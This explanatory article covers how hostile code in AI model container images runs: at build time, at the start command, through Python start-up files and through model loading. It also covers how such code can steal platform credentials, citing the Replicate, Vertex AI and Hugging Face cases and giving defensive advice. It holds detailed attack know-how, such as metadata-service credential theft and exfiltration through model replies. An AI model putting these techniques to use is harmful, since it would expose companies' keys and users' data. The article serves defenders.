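# Malicious code in AI model container images and the security of model-serving platforms

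## What is a model container image, and who runs it?

A container image is a packaged file system plus settings, from which a computer can start a container. A container is an isolated process with its own view of files, users and network, and it may share a machine with other containers. Software teams like images because the package carries everything a program needs, down to the operating system's libraries, so the program runs the same way on a laptop and in a data centre. A model container image holds an AI model, or the software that serves one, and the container started from it answers prediction requests. Developers publish such images for strangers to download. Companies also upload them to model-serving platforms, which run models for customers and return the predictions.

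Whoever starts an image runs its author's programs, with whatever access the surrounding machine and network give them. The *Images* documentation page for Kubernetes, a widely used open-source system for running containers across many machines, describes images as "executable software bundles". It is wrong to think of an image as data, as people who download a model often do, although that is nearly right for some other ways of sharing a model.

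### Building and starting an image

Most authors write a Dockerfile, a text file of build instructions, and a tool such as Docker builds the image from it. The RUN instruction executes a command during the build, for example to install a library, and saves the result in the image (Docker, 2024). ENTRYPOINT and CMD set the start command, which runs when a container starts. ENTRYPOINT names the program and CMD gives its default arguments. If the author leaves out ENTRYPOINT, CMD gives the whole command (Docker, 2024). An author's code can therefore run both on the machine that builds the image and on the machine that starts a container from it.

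Each build step that changes files produces a layer, which records the files that the step added, altered or removed. Authors usually start with someone else's image and add their own layers on top. Docker's *What is an image?* describes a small teaching image that serves a web page and has eight layers. The top layer (1.6 MB) holds the page. The seven below it come from an existing image of the nginx web server, and the lowest is a 7.66 MB base file system. Model images are built in the same way, often on base images from the chip maker Nvidia, so their authors distribute a good deal of code that they did not write and may never have read.

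Docker contributed its container format to a common standard in 2015, when it launched the Open Container Initiative with CoreOS and other companies. The Initiative is a standards body under the Linux Foundation. Its specification defines an image as layers, an image configuration and a manifest. The layers are archives of files. The image configuration is a short text file that records the start command, the working directory, the user account the program runs under, and the environment variables, named values that a program can read while it runs. The manifest lists one configuration and any number of layers, with the size and digest of each.

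The settings in the configuration are defaults that whoever starts the container may replace. If the image's author does not set a user, the specification leaves that choice to the software that starts the container.

A digest is a short string that a hash function computes from the exact bytes of a file. Nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same digest under SHA-256, the function that the specification recommends. The manifest contains the digests of all the image's parts, so changing a single byte in one layer changes that layer's digest, the manifest and the digest of the whole image. Someone who has the right digest from a trustworthy source can therefore download the image from an untrustworthy server, recompute the hash and know that nobody has altered the image. This check does not show whether the original image was harmless. It also does not show who approved the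 image, which requires a signature.

Publishers push their images to a registry, a server that stores and distributes container images. Docker Hub, the default public registry, holds more than 100,000 images, according to Docker. People request an image by name, usually with a tag at the end, such as v1.42.0. The publisher can move a tag to a different image at any time, whereas a digest is an identifier that always refers to the same content. Kubernetes warns that if a tag moves, a group of machines can end up running a mix of old and new code, and advises operators who want the same code every time to specify the image by its digest. By default, an operator who writes only "busybox" gets the image currently tagged "latest" under that name on Docker Hub.

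To start the container, the machine looks up the tag's digest in the registry, downloads the layers it lacks, and unpacks them in order into one file system. It then reads the image configuration and launches the start command, which becomes the first process in the container and the parent of all the others. By default, Kubernetes does not contact the registry if the machine already has an image with that name and tag, unless the tag is "latest". If the tag has since been moved to a different image, a company may run the copy it inspected last month on its old machines and the different image, under the same name, on a new one.

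### Weights, repositories and images

A publisher can share the same model in several forms, which differ in how much of the running software the recipient still chooses.

The smallest form is a file of weights, the numbers that training produced. The recipient supplies the operating system, Python, the library that does the arithmetic and the server that takes requests. How safe this is depends on the file format. A safetensors file holds only arrays of numbers. PyTorch, the most popular machine-learning library, builds its own weights files on pickle, Python's standard format for saving objects. *AI/ML Services Attack Surface*, a chapter of the online security course Attacking Cloud Service Providers, stresses that a pickle file can contain instructions that run when a program loads it.

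Many models come instead as a repository, a folder that holds the weights together with Python code for loading and running them. The recipient knowingly runs the publisher's code, but chooses the operating system and can read the code first. The example in the README of *Cog*, Replicate's open-source packaging tool, is about thirty lines long. One file, cog.yaml, lists the Python version, the system packages, and whether the model needs a GPU, the graphics processor on which most large models run. Another, run.py, has one function that loads the weights into memory and one that runs the model on a user's picture and returns the result. A programmer could check both files in a few minutes, though not the outside packages they require.

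One command then turns this repository into a full image. Cog adds Nvidia's base image, the chosen version of Python and an HTTP server, which answers web requests. Someone with Docker can run the image and send it a picture without installing anything else. The format spread because this helps researchers who could not get a model into production without an engineer. Cog's two founders had seen this problem; one had built similar tools at Spotify, and the other had worked at Docker. The example loads its weights from a PyTorch file, so the image also carries any danger in that format.

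The recipient of a model container image chooses almost nothing in it and can check little of it. The author supplies the operating system files, the libraries, the server and the start command, many of them as compiled programs that no one can simply read. The Open Container Initiative's format allows an image configuration to include a history of the commands that produced each layer, but it doesn't require this history and has no way to check that it is true.

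Developers can push Cog images to Replicate's registry, r8.im, or to any other registry, and the images run wherever Docker images run. The same image can therefore end up on a commercial platform or on a stranger's workstation.

Hosting companies accept custom containers in different ways. Hugging Face, which hosts models, datasets and small web applications, takes a Dockerfile, the recipe for an image, and builds the image itself. According to Hugging Face's *Docker Spaces*, a user creates a Space, the company's name for a hosted application, sets its type to "docker" and adds the Dockerfile. Visitors reach the application through one port, 7860 by default, though the container can open any number of other ports internally. The program runs under user ID 1000, an ordinary account without administrator rights. The Space's owner can also store secrets in its settings, such as access keys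 for other services. The Dockerfile can read these secrets during the build, and the running program can read them as environment variables.

The large clouds ask customers for a finished image. Google Cloud's *Custom container requirements for inference* requires customers to push the image to Google's own registry and to have it run an HTTP server, which can be written in any programming language. The image can include the model weights. If it doesn't, the customer names a storage folder, Google copies it to a storage area that Google manages, and the customer's start command downloads the copy. Google periodically sends the container a health check and counts it as healthy if it returns the status code for success within ten seconds, ignoring the rest of the reply. The requirements also cover the port, the format of predictions and the permission to fetch the image. They specify how the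 container must respond to requests and leave the rest of its behaviour to the customer.

Amazon's SageMaker AI starts a customer's image with the command "docker run image serve", according to AWS's *Custom Inference Code with Hosting Services*. The command passes "serve" as an argument to the program the customer specified in the image's ENTRYPOINT, and that program's code determines what the argument does.

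A model container image may contain the software that serves a model without containing the model itself. Google Cloud's *Deploy open models with a custom vLLM container* describes an image built around vLLM, a program that serves openly available language models. The same image can serve many models, one after another, and whoever controls it controls the software that handles every request to them.

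### Inside a model-serving platform

What a container can reach depends on the platform around it. *Attacking Cloud Service Providers* argues that, beneath the branding, the well-known AI platforms consist of containers or small virtual machines on shared hardware, with a control plane, the management software that creates and places them. If that software is Kubernetes, the machines form a cluster, and each machine is called a node.

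Kubernetes places containers on nodes in units called pods. Kubernetes' *Pods* defines a pod as a group of one or more containers that always run together on the same node, share one network address and may share storage. Containers in a pod reach each other as if they were programs on a single computer. Platforms use this to run a helper container, called a sidecar, beside the main one for jobs such as refreshing files or managing network traffic.

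Replicate is a well-documented example, since both the company and an outside research team described its platform in 2024. A big part of Replicate's business "boils down to taking code from users", write nickstenning, philandstuff and zeke (2024) in *Shared network vulnerability disclosure*, a post on the company's blog. Each model runs beside a trusted service called "director", which gives the model its instructions. Only director communicates with the rest of Replicate and holds the access tokens for doing so. The model can reach only the network services it needs. This design is sensible because it keeps the secrets out of the container that runs a customer's code, but they remain in the same pod.

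The other description comes from *The risk in malicious AI models*, by researchers at the cloud security company Wiz, who uploaded their own container and examined its surroundings. They report that it ran as root, Linux's administrator account, in a Kubernetes pod on Google's cloud. The neighbouring container kept a connection open to a request queue in Redis, an open-source database that holds its data in memory. An entry in the queue identified the model and contained the customer's input, some information about the customer, and a web address for the platform to notify as the prediction progressed. The queue also carried results and served many customers at once.

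In cloud computing, each of those customers is called a tenant, meaning a customer who shares the platform's machines with others. Sharing saves money, especially on GPUs, which are too expensive to leave idle. But it also brings tenants into contact, including in the request queue and on the node. Containers on the same node share the core of its operating system, so a container escape, in which code in a container gains access to the host machine, can expose every other tenant on that node.

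A third meeting point is the platform's internal registry, which stores the images that customers upload or that the platform builds for them. According to the Kubernetes documentation, once a node has downloaded a tenant's private image, other tenants' pods may be able to start it from the local copy unless the operator makes every pod check with the registry first. Since version 1.35, Kubernetes has by default verified a pod's right to use such an image even when the node already has a copy.

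A program on a platform may also have a service account, which gives it an identity and permissions of its own, much as an ordinary account does for a person. On Google Cloud, the service account that a custom container uses by default can read the stored copy of the customer's model, and the customer can substitute an account with broader permissions. Replicate had attached no Kubernetes service account to the pod that Wiz examined, so the researchers' code could not send commands to the cluster.

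Most cloud machines also have a metadata service, an address inside the machine that can provide temporary credentials for it so that programs don't have to store passwords. A container that can reach this service may be able to get the machine's credentials instead of its own. According to Attacking Cloud Service Providers, some platforms run a customer's job in a project that belongs to the provider, under an identity that the provider created and the customer never sees.

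### The two victims

A hostile image can harm two quite different parties.

The first is the platform, along with its other tenants, when a customer uploads the image. The attacker only has to sign up, upload the image and request a prediction. These are ordinary uses of the service, and they require no stolen password or software flaw. Running unknown code is the platform's business, so its safety depends on what that code can reach: the queue, the internal registry, the helper container's secrets and the node. The other tenants are in a worse position because they can't control whose container runs next to theirs, even if they have examined their own images carefully.

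The second victim is a person or company that runs an image published by someone else. The attacker is the publisher, or someone who has taken over the publisher's account and moved a trusted tag to a new image. The attack puts the victim's own assets at risk, including access keys in environment variables, stored data that the service account can read, and files on a workstation. Wiz, whose team had by then breached two platforms, suspects that companies commonly run models from untrusted sources, but gives no count. Docker helps a little by labeling some images on Docker Hub as official or from verified publishers, which indicates who made them.

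A malicious image can harm both the hosting platform and the customer who deploys it. If a company downloads a model image from a public registry for convenience and deploys it on a hosting platform, the platform treats it as a paying customer's code. Strong isolation between tenants would protect the platform's other customers, but not the keys that the company gave the container.

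## When does code inside the image run?

Code runs at seven points between the writing of a Dockerfile and the answer to a prediction request: during the build, while the host prepares the container, at the start command, when Python starts, when Python imports libraries, when the model loads, and when a request arrives. Downloading an image only copies and unpacks files, so unless the unpacking software has a flaw, a person can download a malicious image, read its files and delete it without running anything in it.

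### During the build

A Dockerfile's RUN instructions execute on the machine that builds the image, and whoever wrote the Dockerfile decides what they do. Someone who downloads the finished image doesn't run these instructions and receives only the files they left behind. Building is therefore dangerous for people who use somebody else's Dockerfile and for companies that build images from their customers' Dockerfiles. Attacking Cloud Service Providers reports that customers' RUN instructions on Hugging Face Spaces executed on the company's own build machines.

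Build commands run in their own container, as root unless the Dockerfile sets another user, and can use the network by default. According to Docker, the person building the image can also give a command temporary access to a secret, such as a cloud key or an SSH key for a private code repository. Docker keeps the secret out of the finished image, but the command can read it while running and could send it elsewhere. A developer who doesn't trust an installation step can turn off the network for that step alone.

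An image can also carry commands that run in another person's build. The ONBUILD instruction stores a command in the image, and when a developer uses that image as a base, the command runs immediately after the FROM line, as if the developer had written it there. This is useful for base images that compile whatever source code a developer adds. The stored command doesn't appear in the developer's Dockerfile, though "docker inspect" lists it.

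A developer can watch each command in the build log, but the log shows only what the command prints, which may be very little for an installer. Docker also reuses the saved result of an unchanged RUN instruction, so a rebuild can put a malicious package back into the image even after the package index has withdrawn it, unless the developer turns off the cache.

### While the host prepares the container

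The container runtime is the program that creates a container on the host. The Open Container Initiative's *Runtime and Lifecycle* specifies the order the runtime must follow. It first creates the container's environment, and must not run the image's program at this stage. It then runs hooks, which are extra programs that it calls at fixed points, for example to set up a network connection. It launches the start command only after these hooks. Further hooks run after the program has started and after the runtime has destroyed the container.

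The host's operator controls the hooks through a configuration file on the host, separate from the image configuration. Some hooks run outside the container, usually with administrator rights over the whole machine. An image's author normally cannot add a hook, but a hook may read files or settings that the author put in the image. The software that connects containers to Nvidia GPUs has had flaws in handling such input. At this point, a user would see only a container with the status "created". If one of the early hooks fails, the runtime stops the container and reports an error.

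### At the start command

An image's own code normally first runs on the recipient's machine when the operator starts a container from the image. That code runs under the user account named in the image configuration, unless the operator picks another. It can use everything the operator gave the container, including environment variables, attached folders and network access.

Operators can replace an image's start command, but they can easily replace less than they intended. Words typed after the image's name in "docker run" replace CMD but not ENTRYPOINT, so the image author's program still starts and receives those words as arguments. Replacing ENTRYPOINT takes a separate option, and the replacement is usually also a file inside the image. An investigator who opens a suspect image with a command shell is therefore running the author's copy of the shell, which makes this a poor way to examine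 an image safely.

An image's author can also set a HEALTHCHECK, a command that Docker runs inside the container, every 30 seconds by default, to test whether the container still works. The check repeats for as long as the container runs, even if the user replaces ENTRYPOINT. Docker stores the first 4,096 bytes of the command's output, which "docker inspect" will show.

A start script can run malicious code, print nothing, and then launch the real server, so a user who checks the container's log and list of processes may see nothing unusual. Large models often take minutes to load, so a few extra seconds at the start would not stand out.

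### When Python starts and imports libraries

Most model servers are Python programs, and Python can run other people's code before the first line of the server. The documentation for Python's *site* module, which handles start-up, describes several ways this can happen. Python looks in its package folders for files ending in .pth. These mostly list extra folders to search for libraries, but Python executes any line in them that begins with "import". It then tries to load two modules called sitecustomize and usercustomize. Version 3.15 added files ending in .start, which name functions for Python to call at start-up.

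All of this happens every time Python starts, even if the program doesn't use the package that supplied the file. The code therefore also runs when the health check is a Python script, and when an administrator starts Python inside the container to diagnose a problem. It could come from the author of the image, the base image or any installed package, and it runs with the rights of the Python process. Attackers have used a start-up file like this in a tampered release of LiteLLM, a library for calling language models. The user sees no sign of the code unless it prints something or crashes. Starting Python with the option -S skips these files, although a server may not work without the folders they add.

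Python is phasing out the executable lines in .pth files. Version 3.15 still runs them and shows a deprecation message only if the user asks for verbose output. Versions 3.18 and 3.19 will ignore them. The newer .start files are easier to audit because they can only name a function, but that function can do anything. An image's author chooses which version of Python goes into the image, so a malicious author can avoid the change by using an older version.

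Next the server imports its libraries. When Python imports a module, it runs the module's top-level code before the program calls any function in it. Anyone who wrote one of these libraries, or a library it depends on, can therefore run code with the same rights as the server, and the image's author has never dealt with most of these people. An operator would notice nothing odd, since every Python server begins by importing libraries.

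### When the model loads

Some weights files can run code when they are loaded. A pickle file can name a function for Python to call while it rebuilds the saved object, and an attacker can choose one that runs a system command. PyTorch's weights_only setting limits loading to arrays and simple values. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025) compares the loading methods of five popular frameworks. With weights_only off, a file can run any code by design. The same is true of SavedModel, the native format of Google's TensorFlow framework, which stores the model's calculations as well as its weights.

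Custom model code is a separate way for code to run. If researchers invent a new kind of model, the standard libraries lack the code to combine its weights, so the researchers publish Python files with the weights. Hugging Face's transformers library, a common tool for loading language models, will download and run these files if the user sets trust_remote_code. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) gives DeepSeek-R1, a well-known Chinese reasoning model, as an ordinary example. The files run with the full rights of the user's Python process.

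The publisher of the weights, who may not be the image's author, controls the code that runs at this point. Some serving images contain no model and download one at start-up, so a clean image can run malicious code from a model repository. Unless the operator has pinned the repository to an exact revision, that code can change between starts.

A person who loads a model by hand has to type trust_remote_code and may see a warning. With a model container image, the image's author has already written the loading instruction and chosen its options, so the operator sees only that the server takes a while to become ready.

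### When a request arrives

The image author's server receives each request in readable form. For a language model, this may include customers' documents, conversations or source code. The code has the same rights as before, but it now has access to this data and can treat some requests differently from others. A company that sends a hundred test prompts and gets good answers has learned only how the server handles those prompts.

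A model can also be dangerous after it loads. Digregorio and colleagues cite work by Zhu and others showing that a model's creator can misuse TensorFlow's own operations to read files and use the network while the model makes predictions. The person who sent the request could still get a normal answer. An operator might notice an unexpected outgoing connection if someone keeps network logs and reads them.

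### What Safetensors protects

Safetensors, which Hugging Face introduced in 2022, is a format for weights files that contain no code to execute. Each file has a short header that describes each array, followed by the numbers. The format is safer than pickle and loads about as fast or faster, but adoption seems to be low. Siddiq and colleagues cite an analysis of two million Hugging Face models that put it at 6.6%.

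The Safetensors format is safe because it leaves so much out, including the model's structure. The recipient therefore needs code from somewhere else to run the model. A standard library often has that code, but if the model needs custom code, loading its Safetensors weights with trust_remote_code on still runs the publisher's Python files.

Formats that store a whole model as data have had more trouble. Keras, a popular interface for building neural networks, describes a model's structure in JSON, a plain text format, and has a "safe mode" that refuses certain embedded code by default. Digregorio and colleagues examined this and other mechanisms that are supposed to load complete models securely. They found six previously unknown flaws, some of them in safe mode, and each let a crafted model run any code. They concluded that the file format cannot guarantee safe loading. They also surveyed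 practitioners and found that security wording in documentation led people to trust these settings despite the flaws. Safetensors avoids the problem by storing less, but these findings are a reason to be wary when a publisher describes a complete model as "just data".

The Safetensors format prevents a weights file from running code when it is loaded, but other code in the container image can still run at other times. An operator who finds a .safetensors file in an image still has to check the program that opens it.

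### The KServe demonstration

In 2023 a security researcher published a walkthrough for deploying a malicious model with KServe, an open-source tool for running models on Kubernetes. KServe pairs a model with a server program and gives the pair a network address. The researcher wrote a short script to load a model with hidden code that runs on loading, put the script and the model into an image based on Ubuntu Linux, and described how to push the image to a registry from which KServe would start it.

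The hidden code did not change the model's calculations or accuracy, so a data scientist who checked its predictions would have found nothing wrong. An image can make correct predictions while the same process copies files or passwords. The demonstration image also ran under an ordinary user account, not as root, but that gives little protection if the attacker wants data that the account can read.

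The walkthrough named no victim. Its author argued that malware sandboxes struggled with containers and even more with models, but this was an informed opinion, since the author reported no tests of any security product. The walkthrough advised defenders to block the server's traffic to and from the public internet, keep images and models in an internal registry that only certain people can add to, accept only formats such as Safetensors, and monitor containers while they run. This is still good advice. The rule about formats would have stopped that particular model file, but the author could still have moved the hidden code into the loading script, which was also in the image.

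### How many repositories run code on loading?

Siddiq and colleagues measured how often publishers ship code that runs when a model loads. They studied repositories rather than container images, but people often build images from them. From a list of fifteen model-sharing platforms, they kept the five that let outsiders list every repository, load the models with standard tools and supply custom code. The five were Hugging Face, OpenCSG and ModelScope, which host models from anyone, and two small collections, OpenMMLab and PyTorch Hub.

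The researchers counted a repository if it had the tag custom_code or contained a Python file with one of the names that loading libraries look for. They also included all of OpenMMLab, which has its own loading library. This gave 46,097 repositories, which the paper rounds to about 45,000. They then traced which files the loading process could reach, which reduced the number of Python files from 128,487 to 67,009. They used Bandit, Semgrep and CodeQL to search for insecure programming, and YARA to look for matches with 7,657 published patterns of the kind that malware analysts use.

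| Platform | Repositories | With custom code | Bandit | Semgrep | CodeQL | YARA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 2,107,935 | 36,697 (1.7%) | 7.7% | 4.6% | 5.2% | 7.0% |
| OpenCSG | 192,556 | 6,165 (3.2%) | 31.9% | 4.5% | 0.5% | 0.4% |
| ModelScope | 68,736 | 3,193 (4.6%) | 6.7% | 15.9% | 5.0% | 6.3% |
| OpenMMLab | 16 | 16 (100%) | 75.0% | 12.5% | none | 75.0% |
| PyTorch Hub | 26 | 26 (100%) | 46.2% | 38.5% | none | 11.5% |

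The last four columns give the share of custom-code repositories in which each tool found something. Many of the findings are minor. On Hugging Face, 78% of Bandit's findings were "assert" statements, which check for programming errors, and 98% of CodeQL's were about the time a program takes to compare secrets. Semgrep's results matter more here because about two thirds of the weaknesses it classified on Hugging Face were unsafe ways of loading saved objects, such as pickle.

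YARA produced no clear evidence of malware. More than four fifths of its matches on Hugging Face came from a pattern for a 3D graphics file format. Others came from patterns for programs that check whether they are running in a virtual machine, as some malware does to avoid analysis. But the patterns for two virtual machine products each matched 1,260 times on Hugging Face and 164 times on ModelScope, which suggests that both matched the same text. The paper's conclusion calls such matches malicious code, but its results do not support that.

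The total could be too high or too low. Most Python packages contain a file called `__init__.py`, one of the names on the researchers' list, so its presence doesn't prove that a model needs custom code. OpenCSG copied thousands of repositories from elsewhere in 2024, so the total may include some of them twice. But Python programs can choose what to load while running, and a tool that only reads the files will miss some of this. The study is strong evidence that publishers routinely ship code that runs on loading, but it tells us little about how often that code is hostile.

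In 612 online discussions of the trust options, the researchers found developers who wrongly believed that trust_remote_code only let a library load descriptive information about the model. As of October 2025, Hugging Face was the only one of the five platforms that documented automatic scanning of uploads, and none fully isolated custom code while a model loads.

### Reading an image without starting it

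A defender can learn a good deal from an image before running it. Suppose a company wants to use an image called photo-captioner, invented for this example, which its publisher describes as a small web server with Safetensors weights. An engineer downloads it to a machine that holds no passwords or keys, then prints the image configuration with "docker inspect" and the layer history with "docker history". In simplified form, with the oldest step first, they look like this:

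```
CONFIGURATION
User         (empty)
Env          PYTHONPATH=/opt/extra
             MODEL_FILE=/models/captioner.safetensors
Entrypoint   /opt/start.sh
Cmd          serve
Healthcheck  python /opt/extra/health.py
OnBuild      (empty)
Labels       source-commit=7c1e02d
Layers       7 digests

HISTORY
 1  ADD base file system
 2  CMD bash                                      (no layer)
 3  RUN apt-get install python3 pip curl
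 4  RUN pip install torch fastapi caption-utils
 5  COPY server.py start.sh /opt/
 6  COPY extra/ /opt/extra/
 7  COPY captioner.safetensors /models/
 8  ENV PYTHONPATH, MODEL_FILE                    (no layer)
 9  HEALTHCHECK python /opt/extra/health.py       (no layer)
10  ENTRYPOINT /opt/start.sh                      (no layer)
11  CMD serve                                     (no layer)
```

The empty User line means the program will probably run as root. PYTHONPATH makes Python search /opt/extra before its usual folders, so a file there named after a well-known library would load instead of that library. MODEL_FILE points to a Safetensors file, which is encouraging, but server.py may load other files. The start command is a script, which is common, and the engineer can read it. The health check starts Python every 30 seconds, and any Python start-up files will run each time. The empty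 OnBuild line means the company could use the image as a base without triggering stored commands. The label is free text written by the publisher, so it doesn't prove where the code came from.

In the history, step 2 is left over from the base image, and step 11 replaces it. Step 3 installs curl, a download tool, which is ordinary but worth remembering when reading the scripts. Step 4 gives no version numbers, so the image contains whatever was newest on the day of the build, including an unfamiliar package called caption-utils. The count at the end of the configuration shows seven layers, but only six steps in the history produced one. The Open Container Initiative's *OCI Image Configuration* doesn't require a history, so a build tool may have left the entry out innocently, but the engineer now knows that the history is incomplete and has to open every layer.

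The engineer can unpack the layers like any other archives. A later layer may have replaced the server.py from step 5, so the engineer should apply all seven in order and read the files that remain. The table lists what to check in those files and in the configuration.

| What to check | Warning signs | What inspection cannot reveal |
|---|---|---|
| User and environment variables | No user; settings that change where programs find their libraries | Which account and secrets the operator's platform will add |
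| Start command and health check | Scripts that download files, or do work unrelated to serving | What a downloaded file will contain on the day |
| ONBUILD commands | Any that the image's purpose doesn't explain | Nothing about images that don't use them |
| History and layer count | Missing entries; downloads without a checksum; packages without versions | Whether the recorded commands are the real ones |
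| Python package folders | .pth files with import lines, .start files, sitecustomize, usercustomize | What the compiled parts of a package do |
| Weights and loading code | Pickle files; trust_remote_code; repositories without a fixed revision | Flaws in the loading library that nobody has found yet |
| Server code | Outgoing connections; copies of requests | How it behaves on inputs that nobody has thought of |

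The hardest part is the volume of code. The engineer can read start.sh, server.py and the contents of /opt/extra in an afternoon, but nobody will read all of PyTorch. It is more practical to compare the installed files with the official release of the same version and read only the ones that differ. This finds a tampered copy of a known library, but it doesn't help with caption-utils if its official release is malicious.

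## Which credentials can a model container reach, and how can they be stolen?

Suppose the engineer who inspected photo-captioner can't rule out hostile code in it, but the company runs it anyway. The possible loss then depends on what the running container can read. Some of the secrets it can reach belong to the company, and others belong to the platform or to the people who send requests.

### What a running container can read

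| Where the code finds it | What it can unlock | Whose it usually is |
|---|---|---|
| Environment variables | Databases, paid services and anything else whose key the operator put there | The company running the image |
| Secrets placed in files | The same | The company running the image |
| Model-hub tokens | Private models and, with write access, the power to replace them | The company running the image |
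| Registry tokens | Private images | The company or the platform |
| Kubernetes service account token | Commands to the cluster, up to the account's permissions | Whoever operates the cluster |
| Metadata service | Credentials for the machine or the job, and through them stored files, databases and private images | The platform or the company, depending on whose cloud account it is |
| Requests and replies | Documents, photos and conversations | The company's users |

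Operators often pass keys as environment variables because any program can read them without extra software. A start script that deletes a key before launching the server may not protect it, since Linux can still expose the first process's original variables to other programs running under the same account. Kubernetes can also place a secret in the container as a file, as in a Baeldung tutorial. This keeps the secret out of the variables that programs pass to the programs they start. But the server has to read the file to use the secret, so in a hostile image, the attacker's server code can steal it. Some published images also contain keys that their creators left there by mistake.

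A serving container may need a model-hub token to download a private model. A thief who steals the token can download the company's private models and, if the token also permits writing, replace a model that other people download. Containers can reach registry tokens less often, because the host usually fetches the image before the container exists. Google's platform, for example, always fetches images with its own account, and customers can't substitute another.

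Kubernetes by default gives each pod a service account token, a file that proves the pod's identity to the cluster's control plane. Datree, which makes a tool for checking Kubernetes settings, recommends turning this off in *Prevent service account token auto-mounting on pods* because many programs never use the token. A stolen token gives a thief the permissions that the cluster's operator gave the account, which may be almost none in a carefully run cluster.

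The metadata service is usually the bigger worry. Every Amazon EC2 virtual machine can reach it by default, according to AWS's *Restrict the use of host networking and block access to instance metadata*, and it provides credentials for the machine's role. A machine in a Kubernetes cluster needs that role to set up its network and find its cluster, but a pod that captions photos doesn't need it. On several clouds, pods can also reach the service unless someone blocks them, and SUSE's *Kubernetes Security Best Practices* warns that they may find the credentials of the program that connects the machine to its cluster. Wiz's researchers reached the service this way from a container on Hugging Face.

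On ECS, Amazon's system for running containers, code that obtains the machine's role can also steal the credentials of every container on that machine, according to Latacora's *ECS on EC2* (2025). The code poses as the machine's management program, and Amazon's control plane then sends it the credentials. The customer, not Amazon, is responsible for blocking this.

Operators need more than one setting to block this route. Datadog Security Labs' *EKS cluster allows pods to steal worker nodes' AWS credentials* recommends requiring the newer version of Amazon's metadata service and limiting its replies to one network hop. Replies to an ordinary container need a second hop, so they never arrive. A container that shares the machine's network gets around this limit, which is one reason to forbid such sharing.

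In July 2026, an intruder used a malicious dataset to run code on one of Hugging Face's data-processing machines, then collected cloud and cluster credentials and moved into several internal clusters, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

### Google's Vertex AI

Google's Vertex AI, now called Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform, is a service for training and running models. *ModeLeak*, published in November 2024 by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes two ways a container on the service could get far more access than its job needed. Unit 42 tested both in its own account.

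The first attack began with a custom job, which runs a customer's container to train or adjust a model. The researchers built an image that gave them a command line inside the running container. Google ran it in a project that Google manages, under an identity called the Custom Code Service Agent. The researchers got that identity's credentials from the metadata service and used them in the customer's own project. There they could create storage buckets (which hold files on Google Cloud), read, change and delete every existing bucket, and reach every table in BigQuery, Google's database for analysis. They also downloaded images from internal Google repositories that their original account could not open.

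The user who started this job needed only the permission to create custom jobs. A company that ran a stranger's training image would have given the stranger's code the same identity.

For the second attack, the researchers exported a trained model, replaced its container image with their own, and deployed the result as a customer would deploy a model from a public repository. Prediction containers ran under a different identity with read-only access, and every attempt to create, change or delete things in the cluster failed. The researchers could still list the other deployments, download their images, and copy every model that anyone had deployed from the project. These included adapters, the extra weights that a customer gets by fine-tuning one of Google's language models. Google's console doesn't let customers export those fine-tuned models.

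This account could read every model in the customer's project, although a prediction server needs to read only one. An operator who checked only whether the account could change anything would have judged it safe. But the attack stayed within that project, and Unit 42 did not report reaching other customers' models.

Google fixed both flaws, but its default identities still had broad permissions. In January 2026, Shparaga and Hasson of the security company XM Cyber reported in *Double Agent* that a user with read-only rights could open an administrator's command line on a cluster running Ray, a tool for spreading AI work over many machines. The user could then take the credentials of the same Custom Code Service Agent and use them to read and write storage and BigQuery. Google replied that the service was "working as intended" and passed the report to its product team.

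Their other finding concerned Agent Engine, the part of the platform that runs AI agents, which are programs in which a language model can call tools. A user allowed to update an agent could hide code in one of its tools and take the agent's platform identity, which could read all of the project's chat sessions and the agents' saved memories. A hostile server can always read the requests it receives, but an identity like this also lets it read conversations from before it was deployed.

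In *Double Agents*, published in March 2026, Palo Alto's Unit 42 deployed a malicious agent on the same service, uploading it as a pickle file instead of a container image. Whenever someone called the agent, its tool fetched the platform identity's credentials from the metadata service, and the agent returned them in its answer. With those credentials, the researchers could read every storage bucket in the customer's project and download restricted Google images.

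A cloud token works only for actions allowed by both its scopes, the list of services it may be used with, and its account's permissions. Google had given Unit 42's token overly broad scopes that covered Gmail, Google Calendar and Google Drive, but by default the account had no permission to open them. In Shparaga and Hasson's case, Google had given the account overly broad permissions that let it issue tokens for other accounts, but the stolen token's scopes blocked this.

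After Unit 42's report, Google changed how customers deploy agents and revised its documentation to explain which accounts the platform uses. It advised customers to replace the default identity with their own service account. It also confirmed that the platform identity could not alter Google's production images, so an attacker who stole it could not have tampered with the software that other customers run.

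This advice works only for customers who follow it. According to Google Cloud, training containers still run under the Custom Code Service Agent by default. Google also tells customers not to rely on the default account of prediction containers for anything beyond reading the model's files, but this warning doesn't guarantee that the account can do nothing else. Customers who substitute another account have to choose its permissions carefully, because Google's ready-made roles often include more permissions than a job needs.

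### Getting a secret out

Code that can read a secret can do some damage without getting anything out of the container, for instance by using the secret to delete files. To steal the secret or the data it gives access to, an attacker has to get it out of the container, and there are three main ways to do so.

The simplest way to get stolen credentials out of a container is to send them directly to a server that the attacker controls. Amazon's SageMaker AI gives containers internet access by default, and AWS's *Run Training and Inference Containers in Internet-Free Mode* (2026) warns that malicious code in a container could use this access to send data to a remote host. Egress control is good at stopping this. An operator can block all outgoing traffic or use an allowlist of the few destinations a container may contact. The rule should cover name lookups as well as web traffic, because a lookup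 can carry a little data.

Traffic to an allowlisted service is harder to stop if anyone, including the attacker, can open an account there. A rule that permits Google's or Amazon's storage service may permit the attacker's bucket as well as the company's, unless the operator restricts the rule to named accounts.

The third way to get credentials out is through the model's own reply, which Unit 42's agent used. Egress control doesn't block this, since the reply travels back over a connection opened from outside. The attacker must be able to send requests, which is easy with a public chatbot and much harder with a tool restricted to a company's staff. The operator can shorten replies and reject those in an unexpected format. This helps when a server returns a number or a category, but less with a language model, whose free text leaves plenty of room to hide a key.

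Egress control also may not protect the metadata service, because the service's address is inside the machine and a rule that blocks internet traffic may not cover it. An attacker who steals credentials from the service can send them out in a reply to a request and use them from another computer until they expire.

With SageMaker's network isolation setting on, the container can make no outgoing network calls and receives no AWS credentials. Outside the container, the platform uses the customer's role to fetch the model and store results. According to re:Post, AWS's question-and-answer site, the platform also still sends the container's logs to the customer's logging service. A secret printed in the log therefore leaves the container, but only people who can read that customer's logs can see it.

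Amazon requires isolation for models that customers buy on its marketplace. Customers who bring an image from a public registry have to turn isolation on themselves. Some images can't run in isolation, including servers that download a model at start-up and two of Amazon's ready-made containers, which need its storage service.

### Theft through Hugging Face

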